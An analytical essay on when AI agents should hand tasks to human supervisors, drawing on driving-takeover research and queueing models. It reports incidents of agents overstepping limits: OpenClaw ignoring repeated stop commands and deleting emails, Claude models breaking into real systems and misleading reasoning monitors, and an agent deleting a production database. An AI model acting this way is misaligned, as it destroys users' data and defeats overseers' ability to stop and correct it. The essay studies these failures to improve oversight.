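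### What poor calibration costs

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) examines Bayesian self-escalation. As a small "junior" model writes, it keeps updating its estimate of the probability that its final answer will be right. If the estimate falls too low, it hands the task to a stronger "senior" model. Handing a task to a person involves trade-offs with a similar structure.

Let b be the junior's estimate, q the senior's chance of success, g the cost of handing over, and k the cost of each of the n steps that remain. Finishing alone has an expected cost of nk + (1 − b)L, and handing over costs g + (1 − q)L. The junior should therefore hand over when

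b < q − g/L + nk/L.

At the end of the task, when n is zero, the agent should hand over if its chance of failure exceeds (1 − q) + g/L. With penalties of 5 for a handover and 1,000 for an error, and a senior who fails one time in ten, the threshold is 10.5%, compared with the earlier 0.6% for a reviewer who misses one harm in ten. The threshold is much higher for a full handover because the senior can spoil work that the agent would have got right, whereas a reviewer who misses a problem only lets an existing error through. An agent should therefore ask permission much more readily than it hands back an entire task.

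Shaikh's formula compares handing over now with never handing over, so it leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. In a simulation of 40-step tasks, an agent that followed the formula handed over 68% of them, mostly at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. With a policy that accounted for the value of waiting, the agent handed over 40% of the tasks, and 96.0% of the final answers were correct.

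Shaikh's central result concerns calibration, which is how closely the probabilities an agent assigns match how often the outcomes occur. At the formula's threshold, the extra loss from acting on faulty estimates is at most L times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best one it could have made from the same evidence. To test the worst kind of gap, Shaikh gave some of the failing tasks in the simulation the signals of successful ones. When 30% of the failing tasks had these signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed help just as much. No threshold can pick out these tasks, because the agent sees the same signals as in successful ones.

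Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. The simulation broadly supports this, although the crude formula fell short by 2.6 percentage points, so the rule matters too. Shaikh also points out that good calibration on average is not enough. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and assigns each a 1% risk, it is perfectly calibrated, but the threshold rule will make it ask about every action or none.

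In a small test on real models, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted 257 programming tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter model as its senior. The smaller model's running estimate was a useful but weak signal of whether it would solve a task. When a task it would solve was paired with one it would fail, the estimate ranked the two correctly about 76% of the time at the end of the answer, but only 51% near the beginning, which is practically chance. An agent that escalates very early is therefore mostly guessing, and waiting for good evidence tends to make it escalate late.

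In Shaikh's test, a late handover only wasted computation, because the junior model could abandon a half-written program without harming anything. A half-finished migration would be harder to abandon. With a fixed threshold, the junior handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, which raised the share of correct answers from 62.3% to 74.7%. The senior model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed, so even a perfectly timed handover would not have saved those. This was a single test of one pair of models on one kind of task, so it provides little evidence of how well a large agent can judge a long job.

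### Rules that rely less on self-knowledge

If an agent estimates p poorly, its designers can choose triggers that do not depend on p. An irreversibility rule is based on L instead, and requires the agent to ask before doing anything that cannot be undone. Suppose a backup limits the loss from wrongly deleting the old tables to 20. With the careful reviewer, asking first is then worthwhile only if the risk of error exceeds about 28%. Without a backup, the loss is 1,000 and the threshold drops to 0.6%. Agents will rarely have good grounds for believing the risk is below that, so "always ask" is a reasonable approximation. Somebody still has to classify the actions correctly, which is difficult because a harmless-looking script can contain a deletion.

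A spending rule makes the agent ask before it spends more than a set sum. A separate program can track the spending, so the rule works even if the agent is confused. The limit has to cover the running total, since otherwise the agent could make fifty small purchases without asking. A spending limit would not catch serious harms that involve no spending, such as copying customer data to a public folder.

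An agent could also ask for help after repeated failure. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested this with an agent that plays Minecraft. The agent counted a subtask as a failure if it took too many steps, and asked a human player for help after more than three failures in a row. On hard tasks, help raised the success rate from 10% to 82% and took up only about 6% of the total time.

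Wang and colleagues also varied how many times the agent could fail before asking for help. On a hard task, making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the person's share of the time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Above three, the success rate dropped sharply, apparently because the agent got into situations it could not get out of. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, a limit of five did not reduce the success rate. The right moment to ask therefore depended on the task, which a fixed limit does not take into account.

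The failure rule also works only if the agent can notice the failure. A command that deletes the wrong server's tables may run without an error message. The irreversibility rule would prompt the agent to ask about such a command, but the failure rule would not, so it makes sense to use both.

### Errors that cluster

A recent error may be a reason to hand over even if the agent has since recovered from it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines whether past errors help predict later ones. In one example, a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. About three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing after it had already inspected the code containing that step.

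Yan and colleagues used a Hawkes model, in which each error raises the expected rate of further errors and the effect then fades. They compared it with a model that accounted for the software project, the type of AI model and the age of the session, but not for earlier errors. Their main dataset contains 161 errors in 163 coding sessions from five projects. They fitted both models to 85 of the sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors.

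The model with a memory predicted the timing of errors better, by 10.0 nats (units of log-likelihood), with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. Averaged over the 52 errors, that gain makes each one about a fifth more likely under the model. The model with a memory also did better, by 4.2 nats per thousand decisions, on a second dataset of 950 benchmark runs with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions.

These gains are modest and come from little data. Only 23 of the 52 test errors came after another error in the same session. An earlier version of the test, with 26 sessions, gave a smaller gain in timing that could have been due to chance. Yan and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They also identified the errors afterwards, with evidence that a supervisor might not have had at the time.

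The data also do not show that one error causes the next. An agent that misreads a file may carry the mistake into its later work, but a difficult task can also produce a string of unrelated errors. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether the agent should ask. If its usual risk per action is 0.4% and doubles to 0.8% after an error, it exceeds the careful reviewer's threshold of 0.6% but remains far below the inattentive reviewer's 3.7%. The cause matters more for what the supervisor does next. If the agent is building on a false belief, correcting that belief or starting a fresh session may be enough, but if the task is too hard for the agent, someone else needs to do it.

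Timing also matters. In the model of the coding sessions, even the slowest effect shrinks by almost two-thirds every 3.2 minutes. Yan and colleagues fixed these timescales in advance rather than measuring how long the danger lasts. But if the timescales are roughly right, the agent should pause at once rather than mention the error in its final report.

Yan and colleagues tested whether handing over after an error improves the outcome, but only in simulation. They trained a policy to switch a project between human and AI control and scored it on quality, risk and cost. In projects that began under AI control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. In projects that began under human control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the human in charge. When they increased the clustering of errors from half its normal strength to one and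 a half times normal, the human's share of the time rose from 0.9% to 73.6% in projects that began under AI control.

The simulation assumes that human checking reduces the spread of errors and that the supervisor sees each error as soon as it occurs. Its results show what a sensible policy would be if both assumptions held. They are not evidence that a real engineer who took over after an agent's first mistake would prevent the second.

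### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account and screenshots. This approach had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a conversation that has become too long for the model. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction in the process.

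At 6:00 p.m. she messaged the agent from her phone to ask what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands to clear out her old emails. She had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by killing all the processes there. By the agent's own later account, it had already trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

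Compaction may not be the full explanation. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, the agent said yes and admitted to violating it. That reply is weak evidence, since her question revealed that she had given an instruction, and a model may simply agree. But the loss of the first instruction does not explain why her later messages had no effect.

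The agent never made a takeover request. Yue intervened because she happened to see what it was doing, like a Level 2 driver who notices that the car is not going to stop. So the second premise was false in this case, and the harm happened anyway. A better estimate of the risk would not have helped the agent much, because Yue had already decided for it by telling it to ask every time.

The rule was weak because Yue had put it in the conversation. By her account, the size of the real inbox both took the agent beyond the conditions she had tested and removed the instruction that would have made it ask. In a car, this would be like worn lane markings confusing the system and also disconnecting its takeover alarm. If the email account had blocked deletions until she confirmed them, the rule would have applied whatever happened to the conversation. The weeks of success on an unimportant inbox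 made matters worse, since she said they had led her to trust the agent.

### Leaving the operating domain unnoticed

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) draws on much fuller records. In four incidents, Claude models taking part in security exercises broke into real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models had left the domain that the exercise's designers intended, and they mostly discounted the signs that they had.

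In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed pieces of the evidence, one at a time, to separate instances of the model that had not seen the earlier work. These instances judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this for only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked the separate instances directly, while the original had to raise the question itself. It did so often, though, and for 72% of its actions it described the evidence as part of the simulation.

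Unlike the agent in Shaikh's simulation, which was misled by disguised failures, this model had evidence that supported the right conclusion and could read it correctly when it was not in the middle of a task. Having something else assess the information would probably do more good than giving such an agent more of it.

Reminders helped only briefly. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with an added message about which systems the model was allowed to touch. When the message came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of the replays. When the model had taken three more turns since the message, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction can lose much of its effect while it is still in the conversation, and this might also have happened to Yue's instruction. Having software repeat the rule at each risky action would be safer than having a user state it once at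 the start.

A second system that watches the agent can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

The exercises were unusual because their designers had instructed the models to attack something, and the models ran without their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated replica, two newer models took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. One of the models in the original incidents eventually identified its surroundings as real and stopped, but in most replays it carried on.

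Recognising the problem may not be enough either. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic had not yet examined as closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent that realises it can't handle a task also needs a way to stop and a person it can alert.

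## How much time a supervisor needs and how much there is

An alert is useful only if someone can respond before the harm begins. The argument against Level 3 depends on the assumption that sometimes nobody can, because the situations a car hands over cannot wait (premise 3) and a disengaged driver needs more time than the car can give (premise 4). Researchers have timed drivers in many experiments, and their results are a better starting point than guesses about supervisors.

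### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control action. Researchers usually count an action as deliberate once the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an earlier meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases, in which mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

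Those figures are averages for groups, and individuals vary more. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some take much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of non-urgent takeovers in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

With a tail like this, the mean is a poor basis for a time budget. Suppose nine drivers need 2 seconds each to take over and a tenth needs 12, for a mean of 3 seconds. A 3-second budget leaves the first nine one second to steer, and the tenth takes over nine seconds after the harm has begun. Takeover time also depends on the situation, so a carmaker could not remove the tail by screening out a fixed group of slow drivers. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic.

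Experimenters most often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and the studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend anything from 5 to 15. If the request comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm because they can't yet see a reason for it. They also use some of the extra time. In one study, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to 3.47 seconds when they had 11.

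Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then slowly getting worse. This is a hypothesis, and they describe experiments to test it. They judge outcomes by comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety to stay high even when the budget is too long. One study in the review found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The evidence against short budgets is much stronger than the evidence against long ones.

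Their proposal is to fit the budget to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The takeover buffer is the time left in the budget after the driver resumes control, when the driver still has to brake or change lanes. In the studies compared, the recommended budgets would leave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Resuming control therefore takes, on average, less than a third of the recommended time.

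The same team tested buffers in a driving simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Each of the 57 participants went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h, with varying traffic and a memory task to occupy them. Each request came 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. Nobody crashed. Drivers with buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk and braked more gently than those with short buffers.

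However, everyone had the same 7-second budget, so a driver could get a 6-second buffer only by responding within a second. The drivers with long buffers were the fast ones, and they may have done better because they were alert or the road was clear. The 7-second budget also ruled out longer buffers, so the experiment could not show whether those do worse. Most participants wanted more time. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to their answers, which predicts that a driver who took 3 seconds to respond would have liked a budget of about 8.7 seconds. Five to six seconds is a reasonable first estimate for changing lanes on a motorway, but it has no special meaning for any other task.

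Premise 4 is therefore true of some drivers, but not of drivers in general. All 57 participants managed in 7 seconds, but they had practised and knew a request would come within a minute.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Requiring a deliberate action excludes pure reflexes but not badly informed actions. A driver can deliberately grip the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites an on-road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving, more than five times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

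Wang and Zhou show that a car is not immediately safe when the driver takes control, and that the danger can grow afterward. They collected recordings of takeovers on real roads, including 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it, measured by the time until the two vehicles would have met. When drivers braked, this time reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch. These were Level 2 drivers, who were supposed to be watching, and many probably intervened because the gap was closing. The gap normally keeps narrowing until the brakes take effect, so the drivers did not necessarily do anything wrong.

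An engineer who supervises an agent can get her hands on the controls just as quickly, by opening a laptop and typing a command. Sometimes that is enough. Summer Yue did not have to work out why OpenClaw was clearing her inbox before she killed its processes. But an engineer who has to choose between repairing the new database and going back to the old one can make matters worse with a quick first command. For agents it is safer to count the stages separately:

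time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time budget.

Noticing includes the time it takes the supervisor to get to a computer, and any delay while she deals with other agents' requests. Acting lasts until the remedy works, which may take an hour if a large backup has to be restored. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what a supervisor needs in order to intervene, including permission, relevant skill and a correct understanding of the situation. If the engineer has to find a colleague who can give her access to the server, the search also takes time from the budget. Any time left over is a margin for errors in the estimates.

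Supervising an agent probably differs most from driving in how long a person takes to notice that they are needed. A driver sits within earshot of the alarm, but a supervisor may be at lunch or asleep. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work and mostly reviewed the finished output. That suited the small, quick tasks they delegated, but it would be a poor way to discover a problem that has to be handled within 15 minutes.

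### Which cases can wait

A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres each second while its driver decides, but when an agent stops between two steps, the situation often stays the same. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a model in which an agent submits a question and continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it finds the answer in existing records first, it withdraws the question. As with the two doubtful customer records, a slow reply only delays the work, so premise 3 fails.

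This may be the usual situation. Only 5 of the 20 deployed systems that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examines in detail need to respond in real time, and some of the others process requests in hourly or nightly batches. These figures describe how long users will wait for an agent, which may differ from how long an agent can safely wait for a person. Still, work that can run overnight can usually pause for an hour while a person responds.

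But events around an agent continue while it is paused, so whether a case can wait depends on what happens in the meantime.

How much time an engineer has to take over a half-finished migration depends on where the agent stops. If it is still copying tables, the engineer can take all afternoon. Once it has switched the shop over and payments are failing, each minute adds more failed payments and more orders that the shop would lose by switching back.

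A live customer cannot wait long either. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that developers of voice systems described delay as their biggest challenge. In most calls, however, a long wait leads to annoyance or a lost sale, and the agent can offer to have someone ring back. A call is closer to a Level 3 takeover when the caller asks how much of a medicine is safe to take and will act on whatever they hear, because leaving them on hold and guessing may both be dangerous.

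A deletion in progress leaves a supervisor even less time. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and that the deletion took nine seconds and left the company down for 30 hours. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had used a single API call, an instruction from one program to another. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the cloud provider's system deleted the backups along with the database. If Crane had received an alert after one second, he would have had eight seconds to read it, understand it and cancel the call, assuming it could be cancelled.

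Yet just before the call there was no hurry, and the agent could have asked about the deletion and waited until the next morning. The deletion was too fast for a person to stop only because nothing had made the agent pause first. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures based on reported incidents, describes the same pattern in other cases. Because agents work in a sequence of steps, there could have been a chance to intervene, but it had passed before anyone could use it. In some other incidents the user objected in time and the agent carried on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work on agents, in which case giving a supervisor more time would help little.

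The effect of pausing an agent during an attack depends on whether the agent is attacking or defending. When the Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured exercises, pausing them would have ended the attack. But if an agent defending a company's network pauses to ask whether it may disconnect a server, the intruder keeps going. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the commuter's, because the danger continues whatever the agent does and a person has to catch up with it. It may be worse, since an intruder who uses agents can take many steps while the defender reads one message.

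Premise 3 is therefore false for much of what agents do, but true often enough to matter. The migration and the deletion became urgent only after the agent had passed a point where it could have waited safely, which is useful for a designer to know. Only the attack and some of the calls were urgent from the start.

### A 15-minute budget

When a case cannot wait, the supervisor's chance of preventing harm depends heavily on how much her response time varies. In an invented example, the migration agent reports that payments are failing and that in 15 minutes a scheduled job will retry them and charge some customers twice. The engineer takes 10 minutes on average to notice the message. She then needs 6 minutes to understand the problem before she can stop the job with one quick command.

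She succeeds if she notices within 9 minutes. Assume that the time to notice follows an exponential distribution, which means that she is equally likely to notice in any given minute, however long the message has already been waiting. The chance that she notices within t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/10), so the chance of a rescue is

1 − e^(−9/10) = 1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 59%.

She needs 16 minutes on average, one more than the budget allows, but adding that minute would raise her chance of responding in time only to 63%. For a 95% chance, she needs about 36 minutes. About 30 of those are for noticing, since e^(−t/10) falls to 0.05 at t = 10 × ln 20, and 6 are for understanding. The budget therefore has to be more than twice her average response time, because a budget based on the mean is too short for her slower responses, just as it is for slower drivers.

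Changing one figure at a time gives a sense of what would help:

| Change | Chance of rescue in 15 minutes | Budget for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 36 minutes |
| She understands in 3 minutes instead of 6 | 70% | 33 minutes |
| She notices in 5 minutes on average instead of 10 | 83% | 21 minutes |
| Stopping the job takes 5 minutes | 33% | 41 minutes |

With these numbers, a phone call that gets her attention sooner does more good than a clearer report. That would change if the problem were harder. If she needed 14 minutes to understand it, her chance would be below 10%, and halving the time she takes to notice the problem would raise that chance only to 18%.

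The exponential assumption also matters. Suppose the engineer is at her desk four times out of five and notices in 2.5 minutes on average, but is otherwise in meetings and takes 40 minutes on average. Her overall average is still 10 minutes. Her chance of a rescue within 15 minutes rises sharply to 82%, but she would need about 61 minutes for a 95% chance. A company that records only its staff's average response time could not tell these two situations apart, so it also needs to know how often people take very long, and why.

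Overlong time budgets may have a similar drawback for agents as they do for cars. A supervisor who gets a warning three hours ahead may put it aside and forget it, or decide that it can't be serious. An agent can send a second message nearer the time, which a car has little time to do. Whether early warnings make supervisors less responsive is an open question.

### What people understand when they return

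The 6 minutes in the example is a placeholder, because no published experiment appears to have measured how long a person takes to understand and repair a live, half-finished task handed over by an agent. Two experiments from 2026 come fairly close.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards everyone answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to extend it without the agent, for example by adding a reset button.

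The students who used the agent had finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. They were only slightly better at extending it, and that advantage reversed once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the better code they had started from. One student said comments in the code showed where to add things, but the code as a whole was much harder to understand because the student hadn't fully reviewed it.

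These students had been present while the agent worked, and nothing was going wrong. An engineer who returns from a meeting to a failing database would probably understand less. But she would know her own company's systems, and an experienced engineer may understand unfamiliar code faster than a student. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time understood more than those who accepted them all at once, but each group had only a handful of students, and those who went file by file were better programmers to begin with.

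The second experiment, *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested ways of keeping people informed. Thirty people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet, with two deliberate errors in each column. With an ordinary chat window, an average of 2.51 errors remained per session. A small display with text summaries of the agent's progress barely helped, leaving 2.32. The Sidekick system showed the agent's state by colour and, when the person returned, paused the agent and replayed what it had done with a spoken summary. It left an average of 1.31 errors.

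With Sidekick, people did not switch to the agent significantly more often or watch it for longer, so they seem to have used their attention better. But Chang and colleagues tested all the features together, so it is unclear how much the replay contributed. Many participants praised the colours, which showed them when to step in. A drawback of the display without changing colours was that one participant felt it "made it seem everything was fine". As in the programming study, the results measure how well people did and give little indication of how many minutes they needed to catch up.

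### What to put in a handover message

Some of the best evidence about what people want to know at a handover comes from driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight professionals who train driving examiners in the Netherlands. Each sat in the back of a car, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system in real traffic jams. They said what they were thinking during 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests.

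When a request came, the drivers checked the mirrors and the space around the car. They also looked for the reason for the request and were confused when they could not find one. One driver saw little going on and wondered what they had missed. The drivers also checked whether they or the car was now driving, sometimes after pressing the buttons too early for the system to react.

Eight experts are a small and unusual group. They mostly kept watching the road, which a commuter reading a report would not do, and having to think aloud may have made them more analytical. A language model identified the themes, although the researchers checked the quotations against the recordings. But anybody taking over would have to answer the assessors' questions, and an agent's supervisor cannot do so by looking around, as a driver might. In its message, the agent has to tell her why it is asking, what state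 things are in and whether it is still working. If she starts repairing a table while the agent is also changing it, they may undo each other's work.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had another agent finish the work. Some successors got only the half-finished code, while others also got the full log or notes on what had happened. The log or notes cut the median number of steps by 20 to 59%, though the share of tasks solved rose less consistently. The structured version of the notes listed the changes, the test results, what was still uncertain, what to check and what might have to be undone. Successors without any history needed the most steps when the first agent had already failed a test and tried a fix, and a person is likely to inherit work in that same condition.

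The full log saved the successor agents the most steps, but it would be a bad handover for a person. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. Summaries were easier to read but could hide the errors. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. Testing handover notes with human readers would therefore be valuable, but the more recent *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) again uses models as the recipients.

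A sensible compromise is a short message that links each important claim to its evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) has a useful format for this, based on coding sessions in which users later objected to something the agent had done. For each consequential decision, it records what the agent decided, what effect that has, what the user needs to confirm and the least evidence that would be enough to judge it. In the 15-minute example, the message might read:

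> A decision is needed by 14:15 on whether to pause the payment retry job. If it runs, it may charge about 40 customers twice. Pausing it is reversible and takes one command. The agent has stopped making changes. The shop is still taking orders, and 212 orders placed since the switch at 13:20 exist only in the new database. Restarting the payment service twice did not help. It is not known whether the failed payments reached the bank. This should be checked before any of them are retried.

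The urgent decision comes first because it requires much less understanding than the whole problem. The engineer can pause the job without knowing why payments are failing. If she can decide after one minute of reading instead of six, her chance of acting in time rises from 59% to 75%, and she can then investigate without the deadline.

The message can still be wrong, because an agent that has mistaken a live system for a simulation will call it a simulation in its notes. KC and Budathoki told the successor agents to treat the notes as historical evidence and check them against the code, but a person with 15 minutes can check only a little. In their structured notes, however, software filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test command directly from the records, and the agent wrote the rest. If the message to the engineer were produced the same way, the engineer could rely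 on the list of changed tables even if the agent had misdiagnosed the fault.

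## One supervisor shared by many agents

The engineer with 15 minutes to pause a payment job had one message to read. If she supervised ten agents, that message might arrive while she was answering another agent's question, with three more waiting. A Level 3 car doesn't have this problem because it has its own driver. Companies have a reason to share supervisors, since someone supervising a single agent that asked one question an hour would have little to do.

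### How the wait grows

Suppose a supervisor can answer 12 questions an hour, or one every 5 minutes on average, and each agent asks once an hour on average. Assume that questions arrive at random and independently of each other, that the time she needs for an answer varies a lot (following the exponential distribution used for the engineer's noticing time), and that she takes questions in order and does nothing else. If λ questions arrive each hour and she can answer μ, a standard result from queueing theory gives

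average time from question to answer = 1/(μ − λ) hours.

| Agents | Share of the time she is busy | Average time to an answer | Chance of an answer within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5.5 minutes | 94% |
| 5 | 42% | 8.6 minutes | 83% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 39% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 22% |

With twelve agents, questions arrive as fast as the supervisor can answer them, and the queue tends to keep growing. The wait rises steeply because she cannot use idle minutes to answer questions that have not arrived yet. When several questions arrive close together, she needs a quiet spell to catch up, and she has hardly any when she is busy 92% of the time.

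The eleventh agent takes only 5 more minutes of the supervisor's time each hour, but it doubles everyone's wait. Ten agents wait a combined 5 hours for every hour that passes, and eleven wait 11. The eleventh agent's question therefore adds 6 hours of waiting, 1 for that agent and 5 for the other ten.

This changes the earlier rule for when to ask, in which a question cost £5 of the reviewer's time. If an hour of an agent's waiting costs £10, the eleventh agent's question costs £65. With a careful reviewer and a possible loss of £1,000, the risk that justifies asking rises from about 0.6% to about 7%. An agent that has information only about its own task cannot calculate this. Some companies make a similar adjustment by hand. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* mentions OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules that the company can adjust when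 staff are short. Escalating less often is reasonable when delay is the main concern, but it means agents take more risks alone when the fewest people are available to help.

The figures in the table assume that answer times vary. If every answer took exactly 5 minutes, the average wait for ten agents would fall from 30 minutes to 17.5. The formula also assumes that agents keep asking at the same rate while they wait, which suits agents that go on with other work. If each agent instead stops until it has its answer, and asks its next question an hour after that on average, ten agents wait only about 12 minutes, because a stopped agent cannot add to the queue. With twenty such agents, the queue still cannot grow without limit, but each answer would take about 41 minutes and the agents would spend two-fifths of their time waiting.

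Supervisors can also share a queue. If two people each supervise ten agents, the agents wait 30 minutes on average. If both take questions from all twenty, the average drops to about 16 minutes, because neither person sits idle while the other has a backlog. Each must then be able to answer any agent's question, which is easier when the questions are about traffic lights than when they are about a half-finished migration that only one supervisor has followed.

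### Agents at work in Anthropic's offices

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), that count includes the hours of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts, and assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore does not mean that every employee has six agents waiting with questions.

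Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent that has finished its work and has no new instructions also counts as waiting. An idle agent may cost almost nothing, and Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

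The greater safety problem is that agents are bad at conveying how urgent their requests are. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children, one of whom is as alarmed by an unopened juice box as another is by a bleeding finger. A supervisor who cannot tell urgent requests from minor ones has to take them in the order they arrive or guess which should come first.

Separating urgent questions from the rest would help a great deal. Suppose one in ten of the ten agents' questions is urgent, and the supervisor always takes an urgent one next, after finishing her current answer. The average time to answer urgent questions falls from 30 minutes to under 10, while the others take only about 2 minutes longer. The benefit disappears if every agent marks all its questions as urgent.

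Anthropic's employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. These are rough estimates, because an automated classifier made them from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Hochstein mentions one employee's solution, an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. This could save a lot of time, but if the agent misjudged an urgent request and put it last, the supervisor would have no reason to look for it.

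She could not check by reading everything herself. According to Hochstein, a person in engineering and research, reading at 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read the output of one week's agent use, and a week has only 168 hours. Supervisors on this scale depend on the requests that reach them, so they are unlikely to discover a missed escalation by chance.

Moving between agents takes effort too. Willison (2026) quotes a separate study of 200 employees at an American technology company, where people who ran several agents in parallel continually switched attention. If recalling each agent's task adds one minute to every answer, the supervisor can answer ten questions an hour instead of twelve. With nine agents, the average wait would then rise from 20 minutes to an hour, and with ten agents the queue would keep growing.

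Anthropic is an unusual employer because its staff build the agents they use and it sells those agents. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the study without its raw data. The finding about attention is still plausible, because it is unflattering to a company that wants customers to run more agents.

### The San Francisco power cut

A supervisor has more trouble when agents ask at the same time. If ten questions arrive at once and each takes exactly 5 minutes, the last agent waits 50 minutes for its answer, and only three get theirs within 15. A longer surge creates a backlog. If questions arrive at 18 an hour for two hours and the supervisor can answer 12 an hour, 12 are left unanswered. If the rate then returns to ten an hour, the backlog shrinks by only two questions an hour and takes about six hours to clear.

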